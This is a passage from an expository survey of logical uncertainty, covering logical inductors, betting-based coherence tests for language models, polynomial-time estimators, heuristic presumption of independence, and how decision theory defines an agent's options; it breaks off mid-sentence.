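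This argument requires half of the sentences the trader buys to be true, not just half of the whole sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore call a sequence pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences converges to p in every infinite selection that an efficient method can pick out, even using the market's prices. They prove that Pₙ(φₙ) then converges to p. If the decimal digits of pi are pseudorandom in this sense, the price of "the 10ⁿth decimal digit of pi is a 7" converges to 0.1. An agent that repeatedly chooses between a remote binary digit and a sure 0.6, valuing the digit at its market price, eventually takes the 0.6 every time. An agent that uses an inductor's prices to choose among its own actions faces a further problem, because nothing tests the estimates for actions it does not take.

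### What follows from the criterion

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea behind nearly all the other theorems. If an efficient method can identify a pattern in logic and the prices keep failing to reflect it, some trader can use the pattern to make unlimited money. The proofs consist largely of designing that trader for each pattern.

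The price of each sentence converges. If the price of φ fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could buy one share each time it was low, sell it each time it was high, and gain at least 0.2 per cycle. The trader has to limit its holdings. If it bought 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second, 1,000 in the third and so on, it would still profit every cycle, but its possible losses would have no bound.

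The limiting prices are coherent. If a theorem's price settled at 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain about 0.1 every day by buying shares that every plausible world values at 1. If φ and ψ cannot both be true and the price of "φ or ψ" settled above the sum of their prices, a trader could sell a share of "φ or ψ" and buy one share each of φ and ψ. The payoffs would cancel in every plausible world, so the trader would keep the difference in price.

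Coherence in the limit says nothing about prices before the proofs arrive. The more useful results concern sentences whose proofs are still far off.

One of these theorems is that if an efficient program lists provable sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) goes to 1. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no proof covers all inputs at once. For each n, the sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" can still be proved by running the program. The price of the nth sentence on day n goes to 1 even if the run would take until day 2ⁿ or far longer. If that price kept falling below 0.9 as n grew, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and gain more than 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the prices to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who demanded proofs, and the source of the sentences to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often supplied results without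 them. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy can reasonably trust the next one before he has a proof.

Inductively coherent programs also have this property, but a logical inductor respects a wider range of logical relationships. Suppose an efficient program lists groups of seven sentences, and exactly three in each group are true, but it is hard to tell which. The sum of the nth group's seven prices on day n approaches 3 as n grows. If the sums stayed at 3.2, a trader could sell one share of each sentence in a group, receive 3.2 and eventually owe exactly 3. As the inductor learns more about a group, individual prices may change while their sum stays close to 3.

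Logical inductors are calibrated only in a limited sense. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the statements to which it gives probability 0.8 are true. Suppose a logical inductor is given a list of sentences that Peano arithmetic can prove or disprove, and prices the nth sentence on day n. If it prices infinitely many of them near 0.8, and the fraction of these that are true converges, the limit is near 0.8. The fraction may not converge, however. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on one remote digit of pi. A price of 0.5 is right for each sentence while its block is unpredictable, but most of the sentences so far will be true after a long block of truths, and most will be false after a longer block of falsehoods. A stronger theorem shows that the average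 error on a trader's selection of sentences goes to 0 if the trader can learn whether each sentence is true before the next one in the selection is due.

If Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence's price converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the axioms do not refute φ but its price goes to 0. A trader can buy one share when the price falls below ½, another below ¼, another below ⅛, and so on. It spends at most 1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit, and at every stage some plausible world values each share at 1. This counts as exploiting the market, even though the shares may never pay anything.

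This theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism, implies that logical inductors violate the Gaifman condition. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, the condition requires it to have probability 1. A logical inductor's probability for the conjecture stays below 1 even in the limit, although its probability on day n that 2n + 2 is the sum of two primes goes to 1 as n grows. The same is true of the consistency of Peano arithmetic. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols goes to 1, but its probability that there is no such proof of any length does not.

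The last group of theorems concerns the inductor's probabilities about its own prices. A program computes these prices, so sentences of arithmetic can describe them. Suppose the price of φ is 0.4 today, but today's prices for claims about next month's price imply an average of 0.6. A trader can buy φ for 0.4 and sell, for 0.6, a bundle of shares that will pay whatever φ costs next month. Next month, it sells φ and uses the proceeds to pay what it owes on the bundle, which leaves a profit of 0.2. A logical inductor's current price for φₙ must therefore approach the expected value of its later price. A related theorem is, roughly, that the inductor's current probability for φₙ, conditional on its later price being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95.

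The qualification "roughly" matters for sentences such as χ, "my later price is below 0.5". A later price of 0.5 or more would make χ false, so its probability conditional on such a price should be 0. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the contradiction by stating the theorem with a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. For a sequence of sentences χₙ, each equivalent to "my price on day n is below 0.5", the prices converge to 0.5 so closely that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side of 0.5 the price will fall on.

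### Early prices, running time and the limit itself

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is changed to 0, because a trader can make only a finite profit in one day. The same holds for any finite number of days. The criterion therefore permits any price for the single bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi on the day of the bet. Levine suggests using an inductor's price as a program's degree of confidence that its opponent will cooperate. In a game played once, the criterion likewise permits any degree of confidence.

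Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this can't be repaired by adding a computable deadline after which the prices of all theorems must be accurate. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and compute a day after which the price must be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. One could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second tries smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the deadline on which the price is still below 1 by more than the margin. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. One search always ends, so this procedure would decide theoremhood for arithmetic, which no program can do.

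Useful deadlines may still exist for particular families of sentences despite this result. The traders nearest the start of the algorithm's list determine its early prices, so those prices depend on the order of the list, which the theory does not specify. This arbitrariness matters for some theories of choice, in which an agent would select a policy using an inductor's early prices.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To test one candidate list of prices, it calculates the combined trader's gain under every way of labelling that day's sentences true or false. With 300 sentences there are 2³⁰⁰ labellings, as many as there are possible numbers for the safe, and the algorithm may have to test a vast number of lists. It does not direct its effort towards the questions that matter for a decision, and an agent cannot use it to judge whether ten more minutes on a particular calculation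 would be worthwhile, which was part of what Savage wanted.

Garrabrant and colleagues agree that their algorithm is not for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which weighs all computable hypotheses by their simplicity. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions, but methods that combine many experts and reward the accurate ones are now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical induction will lead to similar methods for logical questions. The idea that seems especially likely to carry over is that a trader can contribute by correcting one inconsistency in the combined forecast, whereas in the usual methods each expert has to predict the outcome. A drawback is that the prices come with no explanation. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge in the shorter paper that the way their algorithm updates its probabilities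 is "not very transparent".

A third objection is that the limiting prices, which look like the ideal that the inductor approaches, fail the criterion themselves. The criterion covers only computable markets, and no program can compute coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic. The limiting prices would fail even without the computability requirement. If a market posted them from the first day, a trader could find out whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking, to more and more decimal places, whether the price is below 1. Ordinary prices don't allow this, because the price of a theorem may still be low on any given day.

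This extra knowledge lets the trader win, roughly as follows. Suppose the language includes an infinite series of coin tosses whose outcomes the axioms leave undecided. A trader that can decide theoremhood can calculate the inductor's limiting prices to any precision, and use them to construct an infinite sequence of heads and tails in which each further toss cuts the probability of the sequence so far by at least a third. It then buys one share in the claim that the first toss follows this sequence, one in the claim that the first two do, and so on. These shares cost less than 2 altogether. The whole sequence is consistent with the axioms, so in some plausible world every share pays 1, and the possible gain is unlimited.

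The criterion counts a gain as exploitation even if it occurs only in a world to which the limiting prices give probability 0. One could conclude that this is too strict, but the proof of non-dogmatism depends on it. A more modest conclusion is that the criterion describes a good way to revise probabilities as proofs arrive, and that it isn't suited to judging a single set of probabilities, even a coherent one.

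### Bounded betting tests for language models

Practical betting tests must use a finite number of bets and give a result the same day. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, defines such tests for language models, which are programs that generate text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Arbitrage is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Dragonevskiy asks the model whether a statement is true and takes the probability it assigns to an affirmative answer as its probability for the statement.

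A bettor in the class Tₖ may bet on at most k statements at once, provided a known rule of logic connects them or they are the same statement in different wordings. It may stake at most 1 share in total. The model's exploitability is the largest profit such a bettor can guarantee. Dragonevskiy says that a model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if this profit is at most ε.

For example, if a model gives probability 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, a bettor can sell half a share of each. The bettor receives 0.6, later pays out 0.5 whichever is true, and keeps 0.1. If the model gives a statement 0.8 in one wording and 0.5 in another, the bettor can sell half a share in the first and buy half a share in the second, for a sure profit of 0.15.

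These tests are much narrower than the logical induction criterion. They check only for a guaranteed profit on a single occasion, whereas the criterion also rules out possible profits that grow without limit over time while the possible losses stay bounded. But they are feasible to run, because for a fixed k the computation grows only polynomially with the number of statements. No known polynomial-time method checks a whole set of probabilities for coherence.

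Dragonevskiy argues that the usual way of training language models makes them give inconsistent probabilities for different wordings of the same question. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a statement and half from one who denies it. The first author uses style A 60 per cent of the time and style B 40 per cent, and the second does the opposite. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the statement probability 0.6 when the question is in style A and 0.4 when it is in style B. These are correct predictions of the text, but a user's choice of style is not evidence of whether the statement is true. A bettor can profit from the difference between the two probabilities, and training on more text of the same kind would not remove it.

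The first experiment covered four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Dragonevskiy decided beforehand to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit within a single question format was below 0.05 for every model, and all four models fell below that threshold. The larger inconsistencies appeared in a later analysis that compared a Russian yes-or-no format with an English true-or-false one.

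| Model | Median profit within one format | Mean profit across two formats | Statements with cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

With a total stake of one share, a profit above 0.25 means the model's two probabilities for the same statement differ by more than 0.5. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but its median exploitability was 0.43 for comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. This pattern fits the argument about training, although Dragonevskiy points out that noticing a match afterwards does not test that argument.

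Low exploitability can be misleading because a model that answers every question with near certainty can be perfectly coherent and still often wrong. A later check found that the 7-billion-parameter model was close to certain on most statements, so some of its apparent coherence came from overconfidence.

Dragonevskiy also trained models against the bettor by adding its profit to the quantity that training minimizes. In the first attempt, with the 1.5-billion model, the median profit on statements and their negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 after ordinary training. But two of the four runs lowered the profit by making the model less accurate. A model that collapses this way may give every statement a probability of 0.5, or give extreme probabilities that agree with one another but not with the facts.

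The next version added a penalty for wrong probabilities on statements whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the median negation profit was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for ordinary training, and the mean cross-format profit was 0.041, compared with 0.116. Accuracy on new facts was slightly higher (0.848 compared with 0.832). To separate the effects of the two penalties, Dragonevskiy removed the bettor and kept the accuracy penalty. The negation profit was then 0.118 and the cross-format profit 0.137, so the bettor produced the improvement across formats, and the accuracy penalty produced part of the improvement on negations. With the same settings, one of four runs on the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed.

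The accuracy penalty serves a similar purpose to the deductive process in a logical inductor. Dragonevskiy notes that a consistent believer in a flat earth would pass every purely logical betting test. In a logical inductor's market, a trader that consistently bet against a theorem would lose its stake when the deductive process proved the theorem.

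## Estimating the answers to computations too costly to run

A logical inductor's probabilities become accurate only eventually, and the known algorithm takes too much computation to run in practice. Yet people with pencil and paper often make good estimates of mathematical facts they don't have time to work out. There are several theories of what makes such an estimate good when computing time is limited.

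### How likely a large number is to be prime

According to the prime number theorem, about one in every ln N numbers near a large number N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(10¹⁰⁰) is about 230, a random number near 10¹⁰⁰ has about a 1/230 chance of being prime. Suppose the agent sees from the last digit that the number is odd. Every prime above 2 is odd, but only half of all numbers are, so the chance doubles to about 1/115. If the agent then finds that 3 does not divide the number, it rules out a third of the remaining numbers and almost none of the primes. This multiplies the chance by 3/2, to about 1/77. A similar check for 5 multiplies it by 5/4, to about 1/61.

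In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) imagines two friends who see a car with the number plate 7614829. One bets that the number is composite and offers the other odds of 10 to 1. The other can do just enough mental arithmetic to see that the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. She puts the chance that it is prime at 0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or about 22 per cent. At these odds, the bet is worth taking if the chance is above 1 in 11, so she takes it. She loses, because 7614829 is 271 × 28099, but her estimate was reasonable given the arithmetic she could do.

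The checks for 2, 3 and 5 can come in any order, because each one multiplies the estimate by the same factor whether or not the agent has made the others. When facts overlap, the factor for each depends on what the agent has already taken into account. About a quarter of large primes end in 7, compared with a tenth of all numbers, so learning that the last digit is 7 should multiply the original 1/230 by 2.5, giving 1/92. If the agent has already doubled its estimate because the number is odd, it should multiply by only 1.25. A careless agent might multiply by 2.5 anyway and arrive at 1/46. If it had learned the last digit first, it would have noticed that this already made the number odd and stayed at 1/92. To avoid such mistakes, an agent has to work out how each new fact relates to the earlier ones, which also takes computation.

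The order also matters if time may run out. Someone who tries dividing 7614829 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on becomes slightly more confident that it is prime each time the division leaves a remainder. The 58th prime, 271, divides it exactly, so the estimated probability that it is prime drops to 0.

### The Benford test

The prime number theorem gives a proven frequency to start from. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) consider a case with no proven frequency, the first digits of numbers far too large to compute. They write 3↑¹k for 3ᵏ and define the later operations by 3↑ⁿ1 = 3 and 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k−1)). Their sequence is 3↑¹3, 3↑²3, 3↑³3 and so on. The first number is 27 and the second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and nobody is ever likely to know its first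 digit.

According to Benford's law, the first digit in many collections of numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For the digit 1, this is log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. Ordinary powers of 3 provably follow this law. The base-10 logarithm of 3ᵏ is about 0.477 × k, and 3ᵏ begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of this logarithm is below 0.301. As k increases, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1 per cent of the powers begin with a 1.

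Every number in the sequence 3↑ⁿ3 is a power of 3, but the sequence includes so few of the powers that it might not follow Benford's law as the full set does. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that it does, and that no fast method can pick out a subset of the sequence in which a first digit of 1 is unusually common or rare. If so, an agent without time to compute the first digit can do no better than assign a probability of about 0.301 to its being 1. A program passes the Benford test if it runs within a stated time limit and the probability it assigns to "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1" converges to log₁₀(2) as n grows.

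A program could pass by having the number 0.30103 written into it. The generalized test therefore covers every "irreducible pattern", a set of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A quick program must recognize the set's members, and each must have a proof or disproof. If another quick program, k bits long, selects sentences from the set, the fraction that are true among the first m it selects must differ from p by less than c × k × √(log log m) / √m, where c is a constant. This bound shrinks just slowly enough that real coin tosses would stay within it. To pass, a program must assign probabilities that converge to each pattern's p.

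Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that passes this test. To judge a sentence, it considers pairs of short programs, X and Y, that both select the sentence. It looks at the earlier sentences that both programs also select and that a time-limited proof search can settle, and calculates the fraction that are true. A candidate probability gets a high penalty for that pair if it is further from this fraction than chance would explain, or if X is long. For each Y, the algorithm uses the X that gives the lowest penalty. It then chooses the probability whose highest penalty across all Y is smallest. If the programs may take T(N) steps on the Nth sentence, the algorithm needs about T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N) steps, so it must have more time than the programs whose patterns it has to match.

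The proof assumes that the algorithm eventually sees many settled cases from the same pattern. In the sequence 3↑ⁿ3, people know only the first two leading digits, the 2 of 27 and the 7 of 3²⁷, and will probably never know the third. A mathematician can estimate a probability of 0.301 that the third is a 1, by analogy with ordinary powers of 3, but the theorem does not establish when the algorithm will reach that estimate. It also does not establish whether the probabilities converge for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Logical inductors later combined the right frequencies with convergence to coherent limits.

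### The best estimate that polynomial time allows

Kosoy considers questions drawn at random instead of a fixed sequence of sentences. A problem consists of a probability distribution over questions for each size k, and a function f, where f(x) is 1 if the correct answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is a program that runs in time polynomial in k and outputs a number P(x) for each question x. Its error is the average of (P(x) − f(x))² over questions drawn from the distribution.

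P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if every rival Q that also runs in polynomial time satisfies

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k)

for some ε(k) that shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or 1 over any other power of k. Some of Kosoy's results use a weaker condition on ε.

Squared error suits this purpose because accurate probabilities minimize it on average. Suppose the agent cannot distinguish between the questions in a group, and the answer is yes for a fraction p of them. If it gives each question probability q of yes, its average error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p.

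For primality, the optimal estimator has no error, because computer scientists have had a polynomial-time test for primes since 2002. Density estimates are for agents with much less time than the test needs. For other problems, even the optimal estimator has some error. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, some of them have a yes-or-no property of the input that no polynomial-time program can guess from the output noticeably better than chance. The constant ½ is then an optimal estimator for that property, with an error of ¼.

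Several laws of probability survive in approximate form:

- **Calibration.** Among questions that receive estimates between a and b, the fraction whose answer is yes also lies roughly between a and b, provided that such questions are not too rare.
- **Addition.** If no question belongs to both L and M, adding an optimal estimate for each gives one for "x is in L or M".
- **Conditioning.** Dividing an optimal estimate for "x is in both L and M" by one for "x is in M" gives an optimal estimate for L among the members of M, provided that M is not too rare.
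- **Independence.** Estimates multiply when the answer to one question contains no information about the other that a polynomial-time program could use.

Some of these results need a slightly different condition, that the error P − f is almost uncorrelated with anything a polynomial-time program can compute. An optimal estimator need not give every theorem probability 1. It may also give probability 1 to an occasional question whose answer is no, so probability 1 does not mean certainty.

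Optimal estimators are also nearly unique, since any two for the same problem differ very little on average. Kosoy extends this result to some false suppositions. If it is hard enough to tell that x is not in M, the probability that x is in L, supposing that x is in M, has a nearly definite value even when x is not in M. An agent can therefore reason from a false mathematical supposition as long as it could not easily have discovered that the supposition was false.

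Optimal estimators do not exist for every problem. Suppose the only question of size k is whether the 10ᵏth binary digit of pi is 1. A program that always answers 1 has no error at the sizes where the digit is 1, and a program that always answers 0 has no error at the other sizes. An optimal estimator has to match both programs at every large size, so it must be almost certain of the correct digit. If no polynomial-time method can predict the digits, no estimator is optimal, not even one that always gives the sensible answer of ½. Kosoy proves the same for every problem in which the answer depends only on the size and is too hard to compute. The difficulty does not arise if the question is instead about a random position among the first 10ᵏ digits, because no constant answer is then right much more than half the time.

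Kosoy proves two positive results under the weaker condition on ε. In one, the estimator may use "advice", a short string that depends on the size of the question but not on the question itself. Every problem then has an optimal estimator, because the advice can be the best short program for that size. Finding this advice may take an enormous amount of computation or even be impossible. In the problem with one digit of pi per size, the advice could be the digit itself.

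The other result covers problems for which a program can efficiently generate random questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers. For example, a program can multiply two random primes to generate the question of whether the smaller prime factor of the product ends in a 7. The program can compute the answer easily because it picked the primes, but finding it from the product alone may be very hard. The estimator generates many such examples, tests every program up to a certain length on them, and applies the one with the lowest squared error to the real question. This can work without any advice, but testing all the short programs is slow.

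### Presuming independence

All these guarantees concern long sequences or large pools of questions, but mathematicians often have a single question and judge an estimate by the argument for it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask what a theory of such arguments would look like. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to predict the behaviour of AI systems. Their basic rule, which the mathematician Terence Tao had stated in 2012, is to estimate the probability of A and B together as P(A) × P(B) until someone notices a reason A and B are related.

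Twin primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by 2. Near 10¹⁰⁰, x and x + 2 each have about a 1/230 chance of being prime, so the presumption of independence gives about a 1/53,000 chance that both are. But if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter, because 3 divides neither x nor x + 2 in a third of cases, rather than the 4/9 expected under independence. Together, all the known corrections raise the original estimate by about a third, to about 1/40,000.

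One of x and x + 1 is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair that are both prime. Yet the presumption of independence also gives a probability of 1/53,000 here, and implies that there are infinitely many such pairs. A heuristic probability accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that everyone has overlooked a correlation.

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity X and a set of arguments and outputs a best guess for X. A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a proof, whereas a heuristic estimator gives a guess even with no arguments and revises it when it receives one. They would like it to have six properties:

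1. The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
2. The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
3. For any proof that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments the program receives.
4. Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
5. Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
6. If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

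The fifth property rules out the mistake with the number ending in 7. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six.

Their treatment of Fermat's last theorem shows how the revisions work. Suppose nobody knew whether a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers, and let a be at least as large as b. For a given a, the shared value of a⁴ + b⁴ and c⁴ in any solution must be one of the a⁴ whole numbers above a⁴ and up to 2a⁴. Exactly a of these numbers have the form a⁴ + b⁴, and about 0.19a are fourth powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of matches is about 0.19a × a / a⁴, or 0.19/a². With exact counts, combining all values of a gives a 2.8 per cent chance that a solution exists.

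| Consideration | Estimate after including it |
|---|---|
| Independence alone | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| Dividing out a common factor gives a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are denser near a⁴ than near 2a⁴ | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

The case a = 6 comes first because smaller values leave no fourth power in the interval. For a = 6 there is only one, 7⁴, and 7⁴ − 6⁴ is 1,105, which lies between 5⁴ and 6⁴ and so is not a fourth power. Checking a modest number of further cases lowers the estimated chance of a solution to about 0.01 per cent. Fermat proved that no solution exists, so the last two corrections in the table, though valid, moved the estimate away from the truth. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues do not require every argument to improve the estimate.

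The same method fails for cubes. It predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has solutions, but only about three with a and b up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. The real reason is a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through this formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The estimated probability that a solution exists then falls from 1 to 0.

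The method did better on Euler's 1769 conjecture that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. The method predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and the smallest has d = 422,481.

A second failure involves quantities that cannot be negative. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y, which measures how far they vary together, is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z. The agent has not computed the covariance of X and Z and presumes that it is 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square is never negative. In this case, guessing 0.81 for the missing covariance solves the problem and gives 0.42. Christiano and colleagues know of no comparable repair for relationships among many variables that takes less than exponential time. Replacing negative estimates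 with 0 breaks the second property and throws away information.

Someone can also mislead the agent by choosing which valid arguments to show it. Suppose X is the sum of 100 unknown terms, each either 1 or −1, and in fact half are positive. The agent's initial estimate is 0, which is correct. If someone proves the values of only the 50 positive terms, the estimate rises to 50. Each proof is valid, but the agent errs by ignoring how the proofs were chosen.

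*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This resembles Kosoy's condition that no fast program can compute anything correlated with the error.

### An experiment against random sampling

When there are too many cases to average directly, the usual method is to average a random sample. In 2025 ARC began using sampling as the standard for judging its own estimation methods. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes the "matching sampling principle", which concerns the average output of a program such as a neural network. The principle is a conjecture that every network has a short explanation of its structure that lets a "mechanistic" estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same time. To rule out explanations that simply state the average, the principle requires the estimator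 to answer a question chosen at random from a large family of questions about the same network.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose a program with n-bit inputs has an average output of 0 according to a rough argument, but a hundred trial inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it has found nothing in the program that connects those inputs to the rest. Sampling is more useful here until someone finds out why the outputs were all 1, and the principle depends on a short explanation always existing.

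Structure helps most with rare events. If an event requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million, it occurs about once in 10¹⁸ trials. An estimator that uses the independence can sample each condition separately, with about three million trials in total, and multiply the estimated probabilities.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks with random weights. Each hidden layer of their main test networks takes 256 numbers, forms 256 weighted sums of them and replaces negative sums with 0. The task was to use a particular network's weights to estimate its average outputs over random inputs from a normal distribution.

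Their method describes the distribution of values at each layer without passing any inputs through the network. It works out how each layer changes the values' means, covariances and higher-order relationships called cumulants, up to some order K, and ignores most cumulants above that order. This extends the presumption of independence: if the agent knows of no relationship among a group of variables, it presumes there is none.

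Wu and colleagues varied K from 1 to 4 and took the true averages from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. They averaged the squared error over all outputs and five random networks, and compared methods that used the same number of arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000, and with four layers by a factor of 10 to 100. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling at K = 4. More evenly spread sampling improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

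They also estimated the probability that an internal value of a four-layer network exceeds 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method had a relative error below 30 per cent for probabilities near two in a million. That many samples would usually include no value above 3.

The theory supports the main result for sufficiently wide networks of a fixed depth. For a network of width n, sampling takes about n times as long as the new method when the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but not the activation function used in the main experiment.

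So far the method saves arithmetic operations but not running time, because minor operations take up most of the program's running time. Its guarantees also apply only to random networks. When Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They still conjecture that mechanistic methods can match any other method of estimation when given a network's training history. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

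### What each approach offers for one question today

Suppose an agent has to bet today on whether 3↑³3 begins with a 1. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues will output a probability, but its guarantee, like that of a logical inductor, allows any value for a single sentence. An optimal polynomial-time estimator first needs a distribution of questions, and several would be reasonable. Even with a distribution chosen, the guarantee concerns the average error at large problem sizes, so an estimator could give 0.301 to almost every question and 0.99 to this one without noticeably changing the average error.

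The presumption of independence immediately gives a probability of 0.301. Nobody knows of a connection between the enormous exponent and the first digit, so the agent treats the number like any other large power of 3. It can act on this estimate and state exactly what it assumed. But the estimate has no error bound, and discovering a connection could move it close to 0 or 1.

An estimation method's past performance can provide some assurance when the new question resembles ones people have checked. For example, someone with a new random network of width 256 and four layers can expect errors like those Wu and colleagues measured. Past performance is less reassuring for an agent that estimates the values of many options and takes the highest, because the estimate it selects is not typical.

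## What counts as an option and whether there is a best one

Suppose we list the options of the agent in front of the safe as "enter the right number" and "walk away with 0.01". Entering the right number is certain to open the safe, so it has an expected utility of 1 and the agent should do it. This advice is useless to an agent that doesn't know which number is right. If the list instead has a separate entry for each of the 2³⁰⁰ numbers, entering any one of them has an expected utility of almost 0, and the agent should walk away. Both lists describe the same situation, so a theory of choice needs a rule for describing an agent's options.

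### Acts, decisions and virtual options

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) sets three conditions for an option. The agent must be able to take it and believe that it can, and any other agent with the same beliefs and desires must have the same option. His main example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She could wade across, but she doubts that she can. Suppose getting across is worth 10 to her, turning back is worth 4 and failing halfway is worth 0, and she gives herself a 30 per cent chance of success. If "cross the creek" is an option, its expected utility is 10, because the calculation includes only outcomes in which she does cross. The expected utility of deciding to cross is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she should turn back.

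Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions it can make at that moment. This gives the right result for the safe, because deciding to enter the right number is worth no more than deciding to enter a number at random. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's view, which Hedden discusses, the agent cannot even decide to enter the right number, because it believes it would fail to do so. Mullen (2018) defends an account similar to Hedden's, in which an agent's options are typically the decisions it is certain it can make.

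A thought experiment based on the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt poses a problem for Hedden's conditions. A demon watches an agent's brain and will strike the agent down if the agent is about to decide to turn left. The agent cannot make that decision, although an unwatched agent with the same beliefs and desires can. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to an agent under this kind of interference. But a demon could block any decision this way, so for any agent and any decision, some possible agent with the same beliefs and desires cannot make it. A strict reading of the conditions therefore leaves nobody with any options.

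Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, proposes conditions of his own:

- **Ability.** Every option is something the agent can do.
- **Cover.** For everything the agent can bring about, there is an option that would bring it about.
- **Maximality.** No option entails another, so "raise a hand" does not appear beside "raise the left hand".
- **Deliberational Certainty.** The agent could rationally become certain that it is taking the option just by deciding to.

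He explains the last condition with an example in which an agent chooses between two berries it cannot tell apart, a blueberry and a poisonous berry. The agent can be certain that it is able to eat the blueberry, since it is able to eat either one. But no decision would make it certain that it was eating the blueberry, so "eat the blueberry" is not an option.

The safe resembles the berries, except that the right number follows from the text of the program. An agent with unlimited computing could become certain, by thought alone, that it was entering the right number, so "enter the right number" would meet Schwarz's condition for that agent. For a bounded agent, whether it meets the condition depends on how much calculation counts as part of making the decision. Schwarz uses standard probabilities, which assume all calculation is already done, so his condition needs a computing limit before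 it can settle the case of the safe.

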